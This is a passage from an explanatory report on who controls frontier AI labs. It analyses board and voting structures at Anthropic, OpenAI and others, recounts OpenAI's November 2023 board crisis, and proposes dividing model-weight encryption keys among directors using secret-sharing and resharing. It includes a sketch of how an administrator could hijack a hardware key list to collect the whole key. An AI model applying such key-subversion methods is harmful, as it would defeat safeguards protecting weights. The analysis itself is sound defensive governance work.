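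SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and a parent company can replace the board of a wholly owned subsidiary with a single signature. Any check on Musk would therefore have to come from SpaceX's directors. SpaceX has since gone public, which concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If he has a majority of the votes, directors with key shares would be in the same position as Meta's.

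### Anthropic's two electors

At Anthropic, whose stock began trading on 19 November 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints and removes four of the seven directors. The Trust is an independent body with a special class of stock. Stockholders elect the other three directors, and the founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes in that election.

The founders cast those votes as a block. Seven of them belong to Founder LLC, which holds a single share of Class F stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use that share. All the ordinary stockholders together have the remaining 49.9 per cent of the votes, according to the same article. Any four founders can therefore decide the three seats, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The founders' 50.1 per cent does not shrink when Anthropic issues more stock, according to thezvi's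 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors the structure could make it harder to remove directors through a stockholder vote.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has one of the seven founders' votes. He cannot choose any director alone, but he can choose three with the votes of three other founders, who include his sister Daniela, the company's president. If all seven directors had key shares and the threshold were four, the trust's four directors could unlock the weights without the founders' three, and could also block them. If the company raised the threshold to five to make theft harder, the trust's directors would need one of the founders' three to unlock the weights, and those three together could block any request.

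Even the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can only elect and remove directors, who would then have to make that decision. All four directors elected by the trust would have to vote together to outvote the other three at a full meeting.

Anthropic's executives also have some influence over nominations. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust elects its four directors whatever the committee recommends, but an executive whom key shares are meant to restrain would help decide who stands for the other seats.

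The division of power may not be permanent. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Some employees also have a special class of stock with votes on particular matters. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. The two accounts are compatible if those parties are the founders and employees.

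After most of the founders have left and their Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with three-year terms. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly moved away from this and towards electing every director each year. A three-year term gives a keyholder more protection, because the stockholders could not vote out a majority of the board at one annual meeting and, unless the charter provides otherwise, could remove a director during her term only for cause.

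### OpenAI's Class N stock

Class N stock gives OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, control of a company in which it has only about a quarter of the equity. According to the agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps the stock, and only that board can decide to give up the stock. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock or to create other stock with voting rights for directors, except Class B stock issued in acquisitions.

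The agreement gives the Foundation the power to remove directors but does not call that power "sole," as it does the power to appoint them. The Delaware Department of Justice makes the same distinction in its summary. Other stockholders might therefore also have some right to remove a director. One possible explanation is that Delaware's default rule gives a class of stock the exclusive right to remove its directors without cause, but not for cause. Even if investors removed a director, only the Foundation could choose the successor.

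This protects directors from investors who want a profitable export. It would still do so after a stock-market listing if the Foundation's rights survive, and Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to confirm that they will. The agreement requires 21 days' notice to California before the Foundation consents to a charter amendment that weakens its Class N rights. It requires no notice before the Foundation uses those rights to replace the company's directors, which the Foundation's board could presumably do in one meeting.

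Christiano's appointment brought the Foundation's board to eleven members, and all except him and Kolter also sit on the company's board. Those nine therefore vote on who sits on the company's board, including themselves. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, as Dina reported.

With everyone present, six of the Foundation's eleven directors can decide who stays on the company's board. This gives OpenAI's directors a power that directors of an ordinary Delaware company lack. If five of the company's directors wanted to remove a colleague for refusing to use her key share, they could not do it as the company's board, but they could do it as members of the Foundation's board if one more director there agreed. The Foundation has no stockholders and its directors choose who joins them, so no outside voters could easily reverse the decision.

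Altman has one of the eleven votes on who the keyholders are, so he needs five colleagues to vote with him. This gives him much less control over the choice than Zuckerberg has.

### The October 2026 deadline

The attorneys general of California and Delaware wanted more separation between the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company, and gave OpenAI a year from its October 2025 restructuring to provide it. As Delaware described the commitment, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, would not serve on the company's board. Kolter was already one such director, and the Foundation added Christiano in September 2026, so OpenAI met Delaware's version about a month early.

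California's wording is less clear. It requires that "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board within the year. "Current" could mean a person who was already a director when the parties signed the agreement, in which case Christiano does not count and one of the longer-serving directors should have left the company's board, or it could mean anybody who is a director when the year ends, which would include him. The second reading fits the purpose better, since the parties presumably wanted to separate the boards, not to move a particular person. Stokel-Walker confirmed in November, after the deadline, that both men were still not on the company's board.

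Two of the eleven directors cannot outvote the other nine, but their votes can matter when the nine disagree. A reported change to the company's bylaws makes their votes more likely to matter in decisions about the chief executive's job.

### The two-thirds vote

OpenAI made Altman harder to dismiss when it restructured, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Under the bylaws adopted in October 2025, dismissing the chief executive reportedly takes the votes of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

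The evidence for this is second-hand. It comes from Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, which summarised an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against Altman. The newsletter dates the release of the court documents to 10 May 2026. Schizer had good reason to read the bylaws carefully, but he was a witness for one side, and a single word in such a clause can change its effect. The report is credible enough to justify examining its implications, but it does not establish the exact wording.

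Dismissing Altman would take a two-thirds vote of the company's eight nonemployee directors, or six votes, so three directors could keep him in his job. The old rule, a simple majority of the Foundation's board, would also require six votes today, but from a different group that includes Kolter and Christiano, who have no vote under the new rule.

The Foundation could get around the rule by replacing directors. Suppose four of the company's eight outside directors want to dismiss the chief executive and four do not. They are two votes short on the company's board. But on the Foundation's board, the same four plus Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the nonprofit's board, have six of the eleven votes. If a simple majority is enough there, they could replace two of the directors who disagree, and the company's board could then dismiss him by six votes to two. Only four of the company's outside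 directors would have to agree at the start, instead of six.

Some directors who would vote to dismiss a chief executive would hesitate to remove two colleagues first, because that is a drastic way to win a vote. Their hesitation might leave a chief executive who had lost the confidence of half the board in charge of the staff and the computers. If the directors held key shares, they could keep the weights locked during the dispute, except for working copies.

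### Which directors should have the shares

OpenAI could give key shares to all of its company's directors, only to the outside directors, or only to the directors who serve just the nonprofit. The table uses a majority threshold for the first two groups. The third group has only two members, so its threshold has to be one or two, and a threshold of one would let either member unlock the weights alone.

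| Who has shares | Shares | Threshold | Keyholders, besides himself, that the chief executive needs to unlock | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine company directors | 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| The eight outside directors | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| The two nonprofit-only directors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Giving shares to every director is the easiest scheme to explain because it matches the board's membership. But the chief executive, as a director, then receives a share of the key that the scheme is supposed to keep from him. He holds one-fifth of the shares needed to meet the threshold, and he can see every request and find out who has signed it.

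Restricting the shares to outside directors removes that advantage with little downside. The chief executive then needs one more person to unlock the weights, and one fewer refusal is enough to stop him. The company would have to define "outside" carefully. OpenAI's agreement with California requires a majority of independent directors but lets the company's board decide who is independent, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish its standard. A director who runs one of OpenAI's large customers could count as independent under a lenient standard and still be reluctant to refuse the chief executive.

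The nonprofit-only directors have the clearest duty and no seat on the company's board to lose, but there are only two of them, which is too few. If both must sign, the weights can be locked when one director falls ill, or when one loses a device and the company has no other way to recover the key. The chief executive would also know which two people to persuade. The Foundation can appoint three more nonprofit-only directors without asking the company's investors. That would allow a threshold of three out of five, which tolerates two absences.

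However, the same eleven people decide who belongs to each of these groups. Six votes on the Foundation's board could replace company directors, and probably nonprofit-only directors too. The three allocations therefore differ more in how many people the chief executive has to persuade at any given time than in who ultimately chooses the keyholders.

How the key shares are allocated hardly matters at Meta, because every keyholder would owe their seat to Zuckerberg. If he held no share, he would have to ask others for the key, and some of them might resign and explain why in public. That is a real deterrent, but he could replace them with more willing directors. The same would be true at any company where the person the key is meant to restrain elects most of the board.

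A company with a controlling stockholder could give an outside body the power to choose and replace keyholders, like the power Anthropic's trust has over four Anthropic directors. The controlling stockholder would have to agree, since a charter amendment needs his votes, and he could later reverse an ordinary amendment. He could bind himself by requiring, for example, 75 per cent of the votes to change the clause, because Delaware law then requires the same 75 per cent to repeal that requirement. Zuckerberg, with 61 per cent of Meta's votes, could adopt such a rule alone but would need other stockholders' votes to repeal it.

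## What happened to OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and most of them gave up their seats. Nobody outside the board could vote on its membership. The dispute is unusually well documented because several people involved have since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

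### Six directors who elected one another

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. None of the outside directors owned equity in OpenAI, according to the statement OpenAI (2023) issued on the day of the dismissal. Three other directors (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd) had left earlier in 2023, and the board had not replaced them.

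The nonprofit had no stockholders. The bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, made the directors the nonprofit's only members. Only members could elect or remove directors, and removal did not require cause.

The members could act without a meeting or notice if enough of them signed a consent, which on a board of six meant four. The board itself could act without a meeting only if every director consented, and a special meeting required 48 hours' notice by telephone or email.

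Four directors could therefore dismiss a chief executive without warning, even if he sat on the board. Acting as members, they could sign a document removing him and an ally from the board. The four would then be the entire board and could dismiss him as chief executive by unanimous consent. Asher Fogel's first dismissal from U.S. Energy Systems was void because his fellow directors had agreed on it without a proper meeting, but OpenAI's rules gave directors a lawful way to act without one.

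It is uncertain whether these rules still applied in 2023, or which procedure the four directors used. The bylaws date from January 2016 and limit the board to seven directors, but OpenAI had nine at the start of 2023, so it had presumably changed at least that limit. (The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which outranks its bylaws, also states that it has no members. Nobody appears to have challenged the dismissal on that ground.)

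The rules that protected directors from outsiders did not stop them from removing one another, and Toner may have been at risk of removal before Altman was. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, for delaying the release of its chatbot. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was to strengthen OpenAI* recounts an allegation that Altman then met directors one at a time to get her removed, playing their statements off against each other. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's case, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever confirmed part of this, saying that he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and had supported it "at least at one point". If Brockman had also agreed, the three of them would have been one vote short of the four they needed.

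### From the dismissal to a new board

On Friday 17 November OpenAI announced that Altman was leaving his job and the board because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had voted to dismiss him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The four directors also took Brockman off the board, though they expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three more people left the same day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

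Altman went home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", a phrase that Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes from a 2026 New Yorker profile. According to the profile, his phone records show that he spent more than 12 hours a day on calls. He also texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied "Sam this is very bad". The exchange later became evidence in Musk's case (Fortune, 2026).

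Murati had moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). On Sunday 19 November the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft with colleagues from OpenAI to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. They suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as one of the new directors. About 500 employees had signed the letter that morning, and more than 700 of roughly 750 eventually did. Sutskever also signed it, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

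Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman would return as chief executive, and the board would consist of Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

The parties took another eight days to complete the agreement. On 29 November, OpenAI published messages from Altman and from Taylor, the chair of the new board. Altman confirmed that he was returning as chief executive and that Sutskever was no longer a director, and he thanked Toner and McCauley for their work on the settlement. Microsoft, which had not been represented on the old board, received a non-voting observer seat on the new one.

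D'Angelo was the only one of the six directors to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, but neither was on the new board.

### How people without votes obtained the resignations

The employees' letter had no legal force over the directors. Under the 2016 rules, electing new directors required the signatures of three of the four remaining directors, or a meeting with at least three of them present. So Sutskever's change of mind did not give Altman's supporters control of the board. Even if D'Angelo had joined Sutskever, Toner and McCauley could have blocked their own replacement by refusing to sign anything and staying away from meetings, but they gave up that veto.

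A mass resignation would have made the directors' veto much less useful. They could keep control of the nonprofit, but they could not make employees stay. If most of the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with valuable model weights but few people able to run the models or train new ones.

Microsoft made that outcome believable because it supplied OpenAI's computing power, had committed billions of dollars to the company, and already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. Employees who moved there could have continued much the same work. Altman wrote on 29 November that Microsoft's leaders "were ready to welcome all of us" if the effort to return had failed. Without somewhere to go as a group, 700 people threatening to quit would each have had to find a new job, and some would probably have changed their minds.

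The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell some of their equity at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and they would have lost that chance if the company had collapsed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers with such a stake, including Microsoft, "superstakeholders".

It is harder to tell how far money influenced any one person. Sutskever testified in his deposition that, on the day after the dismissal, he was not concerned about losing his equity. At the trial in May 2026 he estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). But that was its value two and a half years after the dismissal, and a large stake does not prove that money changed his mind. Employees could also have signed the letter because they admired Altman, feared for their projects or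 thought the directors had behaved badly.

The directors also had to consider whether OpenAI's collapse would be consistent with their duty to the nonprofit's mission. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

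Both positions are possible readings of the directors' duty. If OpenAI was making AI more dangerous, they might have served humanity by letting it fail. But if its staff were going to do the same work at Microsoft, where directors answer to stockholders, letting OpenAI fail would have removed the nonprofit's control without slowing the work. Microsoft's offer therefore gave even a director who cared only about the mission a reason to settle.

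Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic after the dismissal, and that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about it (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). The talks soon failed because of what he called "practical obstacles", according to the Marketing AI Institute. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more supportive of the merger than he was, and said that Toner had suggested it. Toner has publicly denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disputes that the others were in favour.

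### Why the directors dismissed Altman

At the time, the directors gave the public one reason, Altman's lack of candour, and no examples. In a video deposition reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said that the directors had "buckets of concerns", including resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. They doubted that they could trust what Altman told them. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* counts this as the first of five examples she gave of Altman withholding information or misleading the board.

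Sutskever supplied much of the written case against Altman. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. At the outside directors' request, he compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it to those three directors in a form that would disappear, because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

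Sutskever has since acknowledged that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and that he passed on several of her claims without checking them with the people they concerned. He testified that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. Murati's testimony does support the memo's general complaint. She said that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

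On a call after the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call told the New Yorker that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Zvi notes that Altman does not recall the remark but does not deny it.

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond. They concluded that the directors had the discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct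 "did not mandate removal".

This review warrants some caution because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and because OpenAI did not publish the full report. But not every finding favoured Altman. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons for firing him. Taylor told reporters that the review also found that the directors "acted in good faith", according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

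The most important disputed fact is whether safety played a part in the board's decision to fire Altman. McCauley testified that the directors increasingly doubted whether they had meaningful oversight of the company, at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. Sutskever's memo covered the same dispute, but he relied on Murati's account and conceded in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, thought no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but his opinion assumed facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove.

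These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The directors could have had no worries about the safety of any product and still felt unable to rely on what Altman told them about safety checks. That would be a breakdown in trust, as WilmerHale found, but it would also directly affect the board's ability to do its job.

Accounts also differ on what Altman did next. He has claimed that he was ready to accept the dismissal until others fought back. The New Yorker's description of long days on the telephone suggests that he was more active. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about an "evil coup", though this does not prove that the two men said it.

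The trial did not settle these questions. The judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims concerned whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so neither the judge nor the jury had to decide whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

### Safeguard, blunder or isolated board

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the episode as the defeat of a safeguard. OpenAI had designed its board to resist investors, but Microsoft and a workforce the company could not replace put Altman back in charge. People from business and government then replaced directors who had focused on AI safety. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience", and by the end of 2024 the company was closing the team she worked on. But she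 had watched OpenAI become more commercial over several years, so the change of directors may not have caused the later decisions.

This interpretation explains the resignations well, but it is less convincing as an account of what the staff thought they were doing. The directors never told them that safety was at stake and offered little evidence of any other problem, so the staff cannot have knowingly overridden a safety judgement.

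If the interpretation is right, directors would be weak keyholders against a chief executive whom the staff and investors openly support. A threshold determines how many directors must refuse, but it doesn't give them a reason to stay in office. Key shares would still be useful against a chief executive who wanted to take the weights secretly, since he would have difficulty getting 700 colleagues to threaten resignation without revealing his plan.

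OpenAI's new directors drew almost the opposite lesson. They said the old board had dismissed Altman hastily and the company was right to take him back. Sutskever's testimony partly supports this view, though he was on the other side of the dispute. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. According to WilmerHale, the old directors expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

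The flawed procedure does not show that the decision to fire Altman was wrong, and OpenAI reversed that decision before anybody had investigated. The directors agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November, and the new board hired WilmerHale on 8 December, so the review could confirm the reversal but cannot have been the reason for it. The lawyers' criticism that Altman had no chance to respond has to be weighed against Sutskever's fear that a warning would have let Altman stop the process. A board that suspects its chief executive of manipulating directors has a reason to act in secret, though secrecy makes the decision harder to defend afterwards.

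On this view, the company should worry less about whether its keyholders can withstand pressure and more about whether they use their power carefully. It could require them to record their reasons for a refusal, hear from the person who made the request, and get independent advice before refusing for more than a few days. Refusing a signature is easier to handle fairly than a dismissal, because a keyholder can decline to approve an export on Friday, ask questions over the weekend and approve it on Monday with little harm done. The four directors could not suspend their decision in this way once they had announced it.

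A third interpretation is that the board was too isolated to carry out a decision of this size, whether or not it was a good one. The board had three vacancies and, after the vote, only four members. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article on the leadership changes, reports that the board's evidence came largely from one executive, Murati, who then championed the effort to bring Altman back. It also reports that Shear, whom the directors had chosen to replace her, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing. The directors had apparently not secured the support of the two people they relied on to run the company.

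The directors also failed to give a consistent explanation in public. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted at the time that the official explanations had multiplied and the reason for the dismissal was still unclear. The directors may have had legal reasons to say little, and some of their evidence would have exposed Murati. But employees were deciding whether to leave, and they heard far more from Altman's supporters than from the board.

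This interpretation has the strongest evidence, because it comes from people on both sides. McCauley complained that the board could not trust the information it received, Sutskever admitted that he had not verified his, and WilmerHale found that the board had neither made a full inquiry nor prepared the people affected. This evidence does not rule out the other two interpretations. Isolation made the mistakes more likely and left the directors with few allies when the staff and Microsoft applied pressure.

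A key-sharing scheme could address isolation more easily than a staff revolt. The company could give keyholders their own technical advisers, direct access to records and a way to speak to employees without going through management. It could fill vacancies promptly so that a few resignations would not leave too few keyholders. It could also agree in advance on what keyholders may tell staff about a refusal. Even with these measures, employees might still disagree with the keyholders.

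Toner stands by the dismissal. Asked in a November 2026 podcast interview whether she would do it again, she answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that reported her remarks in Spanish. This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that the directors did not expect to destabilise the company, if they expected an unpleasant week but not a threat from nearly the whole staff. Toner also argued that things are going badly if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and that more people with different perspectives should take part. Her argument supports dividing control of the weights, whoever the keyholders are, although she was not discussing encryption keys.

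A single case cannot show how often staff would defeat a board in a similar dispute. In 2023, OpenAI had an unusually popular chief executive, a pending sale of employees' equity and a business partner ready to hire all its staff. Market Basket's chief executive won a similar fight in 2014 but lost the next one in 2025, against directors who had anticipated a walkout.

Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI's directors had published their evidence on the first day, or if Toner and McCauley had refused to leave the board. Employees sometimes threaten to resign and then stay. If only a third had left, the directors might still have had a working laboratory, or they might have lost the employees they needed most.

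The dispute was about who should run the company, not who could use the model weights, and no public account suggests that anyone tried to copy or lock them. The episode shows how much pressure the outside directors faced over a dismissal, and most of them gave way within five days. Refusing to unlock the weights might provoke less opposition if it only delayed an export, which few employees would notice, or much more if it stopped the company from serving its customers. A separate problem is what would happen to departing directors' key shares in such a crisis.

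### Changes to the board since the crisis

The last board changes to result directly from the crisis came on 8 March 2024. Altman regained his seat after the WilmerHale review, and OpenAI elected three other directors as part of the expansion agreed in the settlement: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive and lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

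As far as is publicly known, none of the board changes after that resulted from a dispute over control of OpenAI. Simo left in 2025 to become an OpenAI executive. Summers resigned in November 2025 after the publication of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which was unrelated to OpenAI. The 2026 appointments served business or regulatory purposes.

The table follows the nonprofit's board, which since October 2025 has mostly, but not entirely, had the same members as the company's.

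| Date | Joined | Left | Type of change | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo | None | End of the crisis | 7 |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | None | Ordinary | 8 |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter | None | Ordinary | 9 |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor | None | Ordinary | 10 |
| 2025 | None | Simo | Ordinary: took a job at OpenAI | 9 |
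| November 2025 | None | Summers | Unrelated personal scandal | 8 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | None | Ordinary | 10 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | None | Ordinary: helped to separate the two boards | 11 |

Microsoft gave up its observer's seat in July 2024, and the board does not appear to have changed further by December 2026. Of the six directors from November 2023, only Altman and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, were on the board at that point.

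## What happens to a key share when a director leaves

A director's authority ends when she leaves the board, but her key share is a number, and she may still have it. If the company does nothing, a former director can help to unlock the weights or refuse to, while her successor can do neither. The company can fix this by resharing, which replaces the old shares with new ones. The cryptography for resharing is about thirty years old. Deciding who may order it is harder, because that person can choose the keyholders.

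### Making new shares from old ones

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) showed how keyholders can replace their shares without changing the key or putting it together. The method was designed to protect against a thief who steals shares over time. If a key lasts five years, a thief has five years to steal enough shares, but if the holders replace their shares every week, the thief has to steal enough within one week.

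In the earlier example, the key was 12 and any two of the three keyholders could recover it. Their shares were 0, 5 and 10, the values of 12 + 5x (modulo 17) at x = 1, 2 and 3.

1. Each keyholder picks a random line that has the value 0 at x = 0. Suppose their slopes are 4, 9 and 7.
2. Each keyholder privately sends the others the value of that line at their positions. The first sends 4 × 2 = 8 to the second and 4 × 3 = 12 to the third.
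3. Each keyholder adds the numbers received, and the value of their own line, to the old share. The slopes add up to 20, which is 3 on a clock of 17, so the shares rise by 3, 6 and 9. The new shares are 3, 11 and 2.
4. Everyone erases the old share and all the numbers used in between.

The new shares lie on the line 12 + 8x. The key is still 12 because every line the keyholders added was zero at x = 0. Combining an old share with a new one gives the wrong key. For example, the third keyholder's old share, 10, and the first's new share, 3, give 8. The full method also includes checks that expose a keyholder who sends false numbers.

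Refreshing the shares in this way keeps the same positions and threshold, so it cannot adapt a scheme to a board that has grown. *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) gives the example of an organisation that decides by bare majority and admits new members. Its method lets the old keyholders pass the key to a different group, of any size and with any threshold. Each of k old keyholders treats their own share as a secret and splits it among the new group.

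Suppose the first two keyholders, with the original shares 0 and 5, want to pass the key to three new people. The first splits 0 using the line 0 + 6x, and sends out 6, 12 and 1. The second splits 5 using 5 + 3x, and sends out 8, 11 and 14. The two of them could have recovered the key by doubling the first share and subtracting the second (0 − 5 = −5, or 12), so each new person does the same with the two numbers received:

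- 2 × 6 − 8 = 4
- 2 × 12 − 11 = 13
- 2 × 1 − 14 = −12, or 5

These values lie on 12 + 9x, so any two of the new keyholders can recover the key, 12. Nobody saw the key during the handover, and the third old keyholder took no part in it.

Creating new shares takes at least k of the old keyholders, but any k of them can do it without the board's permission and give the new shares to anyone they like.

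### Why the old shares must go

Resharing does not cancel the old shares. In the example, 0 and 5 still give 12, so two old keyholders who kept their numbers could unlock any file encrypted with that key.

The handover is safe if fewer old shares survive than the threshold requires. Desmedt and Jajodia showed that it is enough for a blocking group, meaning enough holders that the rest cannot reach the threshold, to erase their old shares and the pieces they sent out, from which those shares could be rebuilt. In a 4-of-6 scheme, a blocking group has three members, so a departing director's refusal to erase her share is harmless if three of the other five erase their shares and pieces.

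Nobody can prove that a director has erased an old share. She may have photographed it, or her device may have made a backup that she doesn't know about. If the company can't rely on enough directors having erased their old shares, it has to change the key itself by decrypting the weights, encrypting them with a new key and splitting that key into shares. It then has to destroy every file encrypted with the old key. This doesn't help if a thief has already copied one of those files, because the old shares will always open it.

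If the board skips these steps and the departing director gives her device to her successor, she may keep a copy, and two people would then have the same share. After all six seats in a 4-of-6 scheme had changed hands this way, twelve people could have working shares, and any four with different shares could unlock the weights, even if all four had left the board.

Doing nothing when a director leaves is also risky, even without a dispute. Three of OpenAI's nine directors left in 2023 before the crisis, and the board did not replace them. If the nine had held shares with a threshold of five and the three had taken theirs with them, five of the remaining six would have had to sign every request, and any two could have blocked one.

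### Who administers the change

Removing a director is easier if the whole key stays inside a hardware security module, which acts when it receives k valid signatures. An administrator deletes her from the list of approvers, and her credential stops working even if she kept a copy. This is a good reason to prefer such a device for a board whose members change, although anyone who can edit the list can also choose the keyholders.

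A split key reduces this power but doesn't remove it. Herzberg and colleagues acknowledged that their method needs a minimal level of trust in "the system management", the people who restart a keyholder's computer after an attack. These people install the correct software and the public keys used to identify each computer to the others, and they never see a share while doing so. But the method also lets the other keyholders rebuild a lost share and send it to its holder's computer. An administrator could falsely report that a director had lost her share, install his own public key under her name and receive the replacement. If he could do this k times without anyone noticing, he would have the whole key.

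At an AI company, the administrators would normally work for the chief executive. Requiring seven of nine directors gives little protection if two engineers can change the list on his instructions. The company could set the device to require k signatures for changing the list as well as for using the key, to notify every director of each change, and to erase the key if anybody forces a reset. Outside auditors would then have to confirm that the staff had configured the device as promised, because directors cannot tell from a small screen.

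### Three rules for succession

A company has to settle in advance what happens to a departing director's share. It could choose among three rules, or combine them.

| Rule | Who chooses the new keyholder | Main protection | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share passes with the seat | Whoever fills the seat | A legitimate new board can act at once | So can a board that someone has packed with allies |
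| The departing director keeps it for a fixed time | Nobody, until the time runs out | Replacing directors does not produce an immediate unlocking | Former directors can obstruct a legitimate board |
| A threshold of old keyholders approves the new ones | The old keyholders | An outsider who wins control of the board does not win the key | The old keyholders can exclude anybody they dislike |

If key shares pass with board seats, someone has to decide when a seat has passed to a new director. This is simple after an ordinary retirement, but after a disputed removal, two people may claim the same seat, and the administrator has to choose between them before a court rules.

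Under the fixed-time rule, the director has a retained share, which still works after she leaves the board. If she kept it for 60 days, dismissing her for refusing an export would not speed up the export. However, the share would not expire by itself on day 61, because the mathematics of a split key includes no time limit. To cancel it, the keyholders would have to reshare the key, and if they needed her help to reach the threshold, she could refuse. A hardware device can enforce the date automatically, as long as nobody can tamper with its clock or settings.

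A split key already requires the old keyholders' approval, since k of them must take part in resharing it. A rule requiring their approval lets keyholders choose their own successors, much as the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit do. This may suit a company whose first keyholders are unusually trustworthy, but later keyholders might not be.

### November 2023 with a 4-of-6 key

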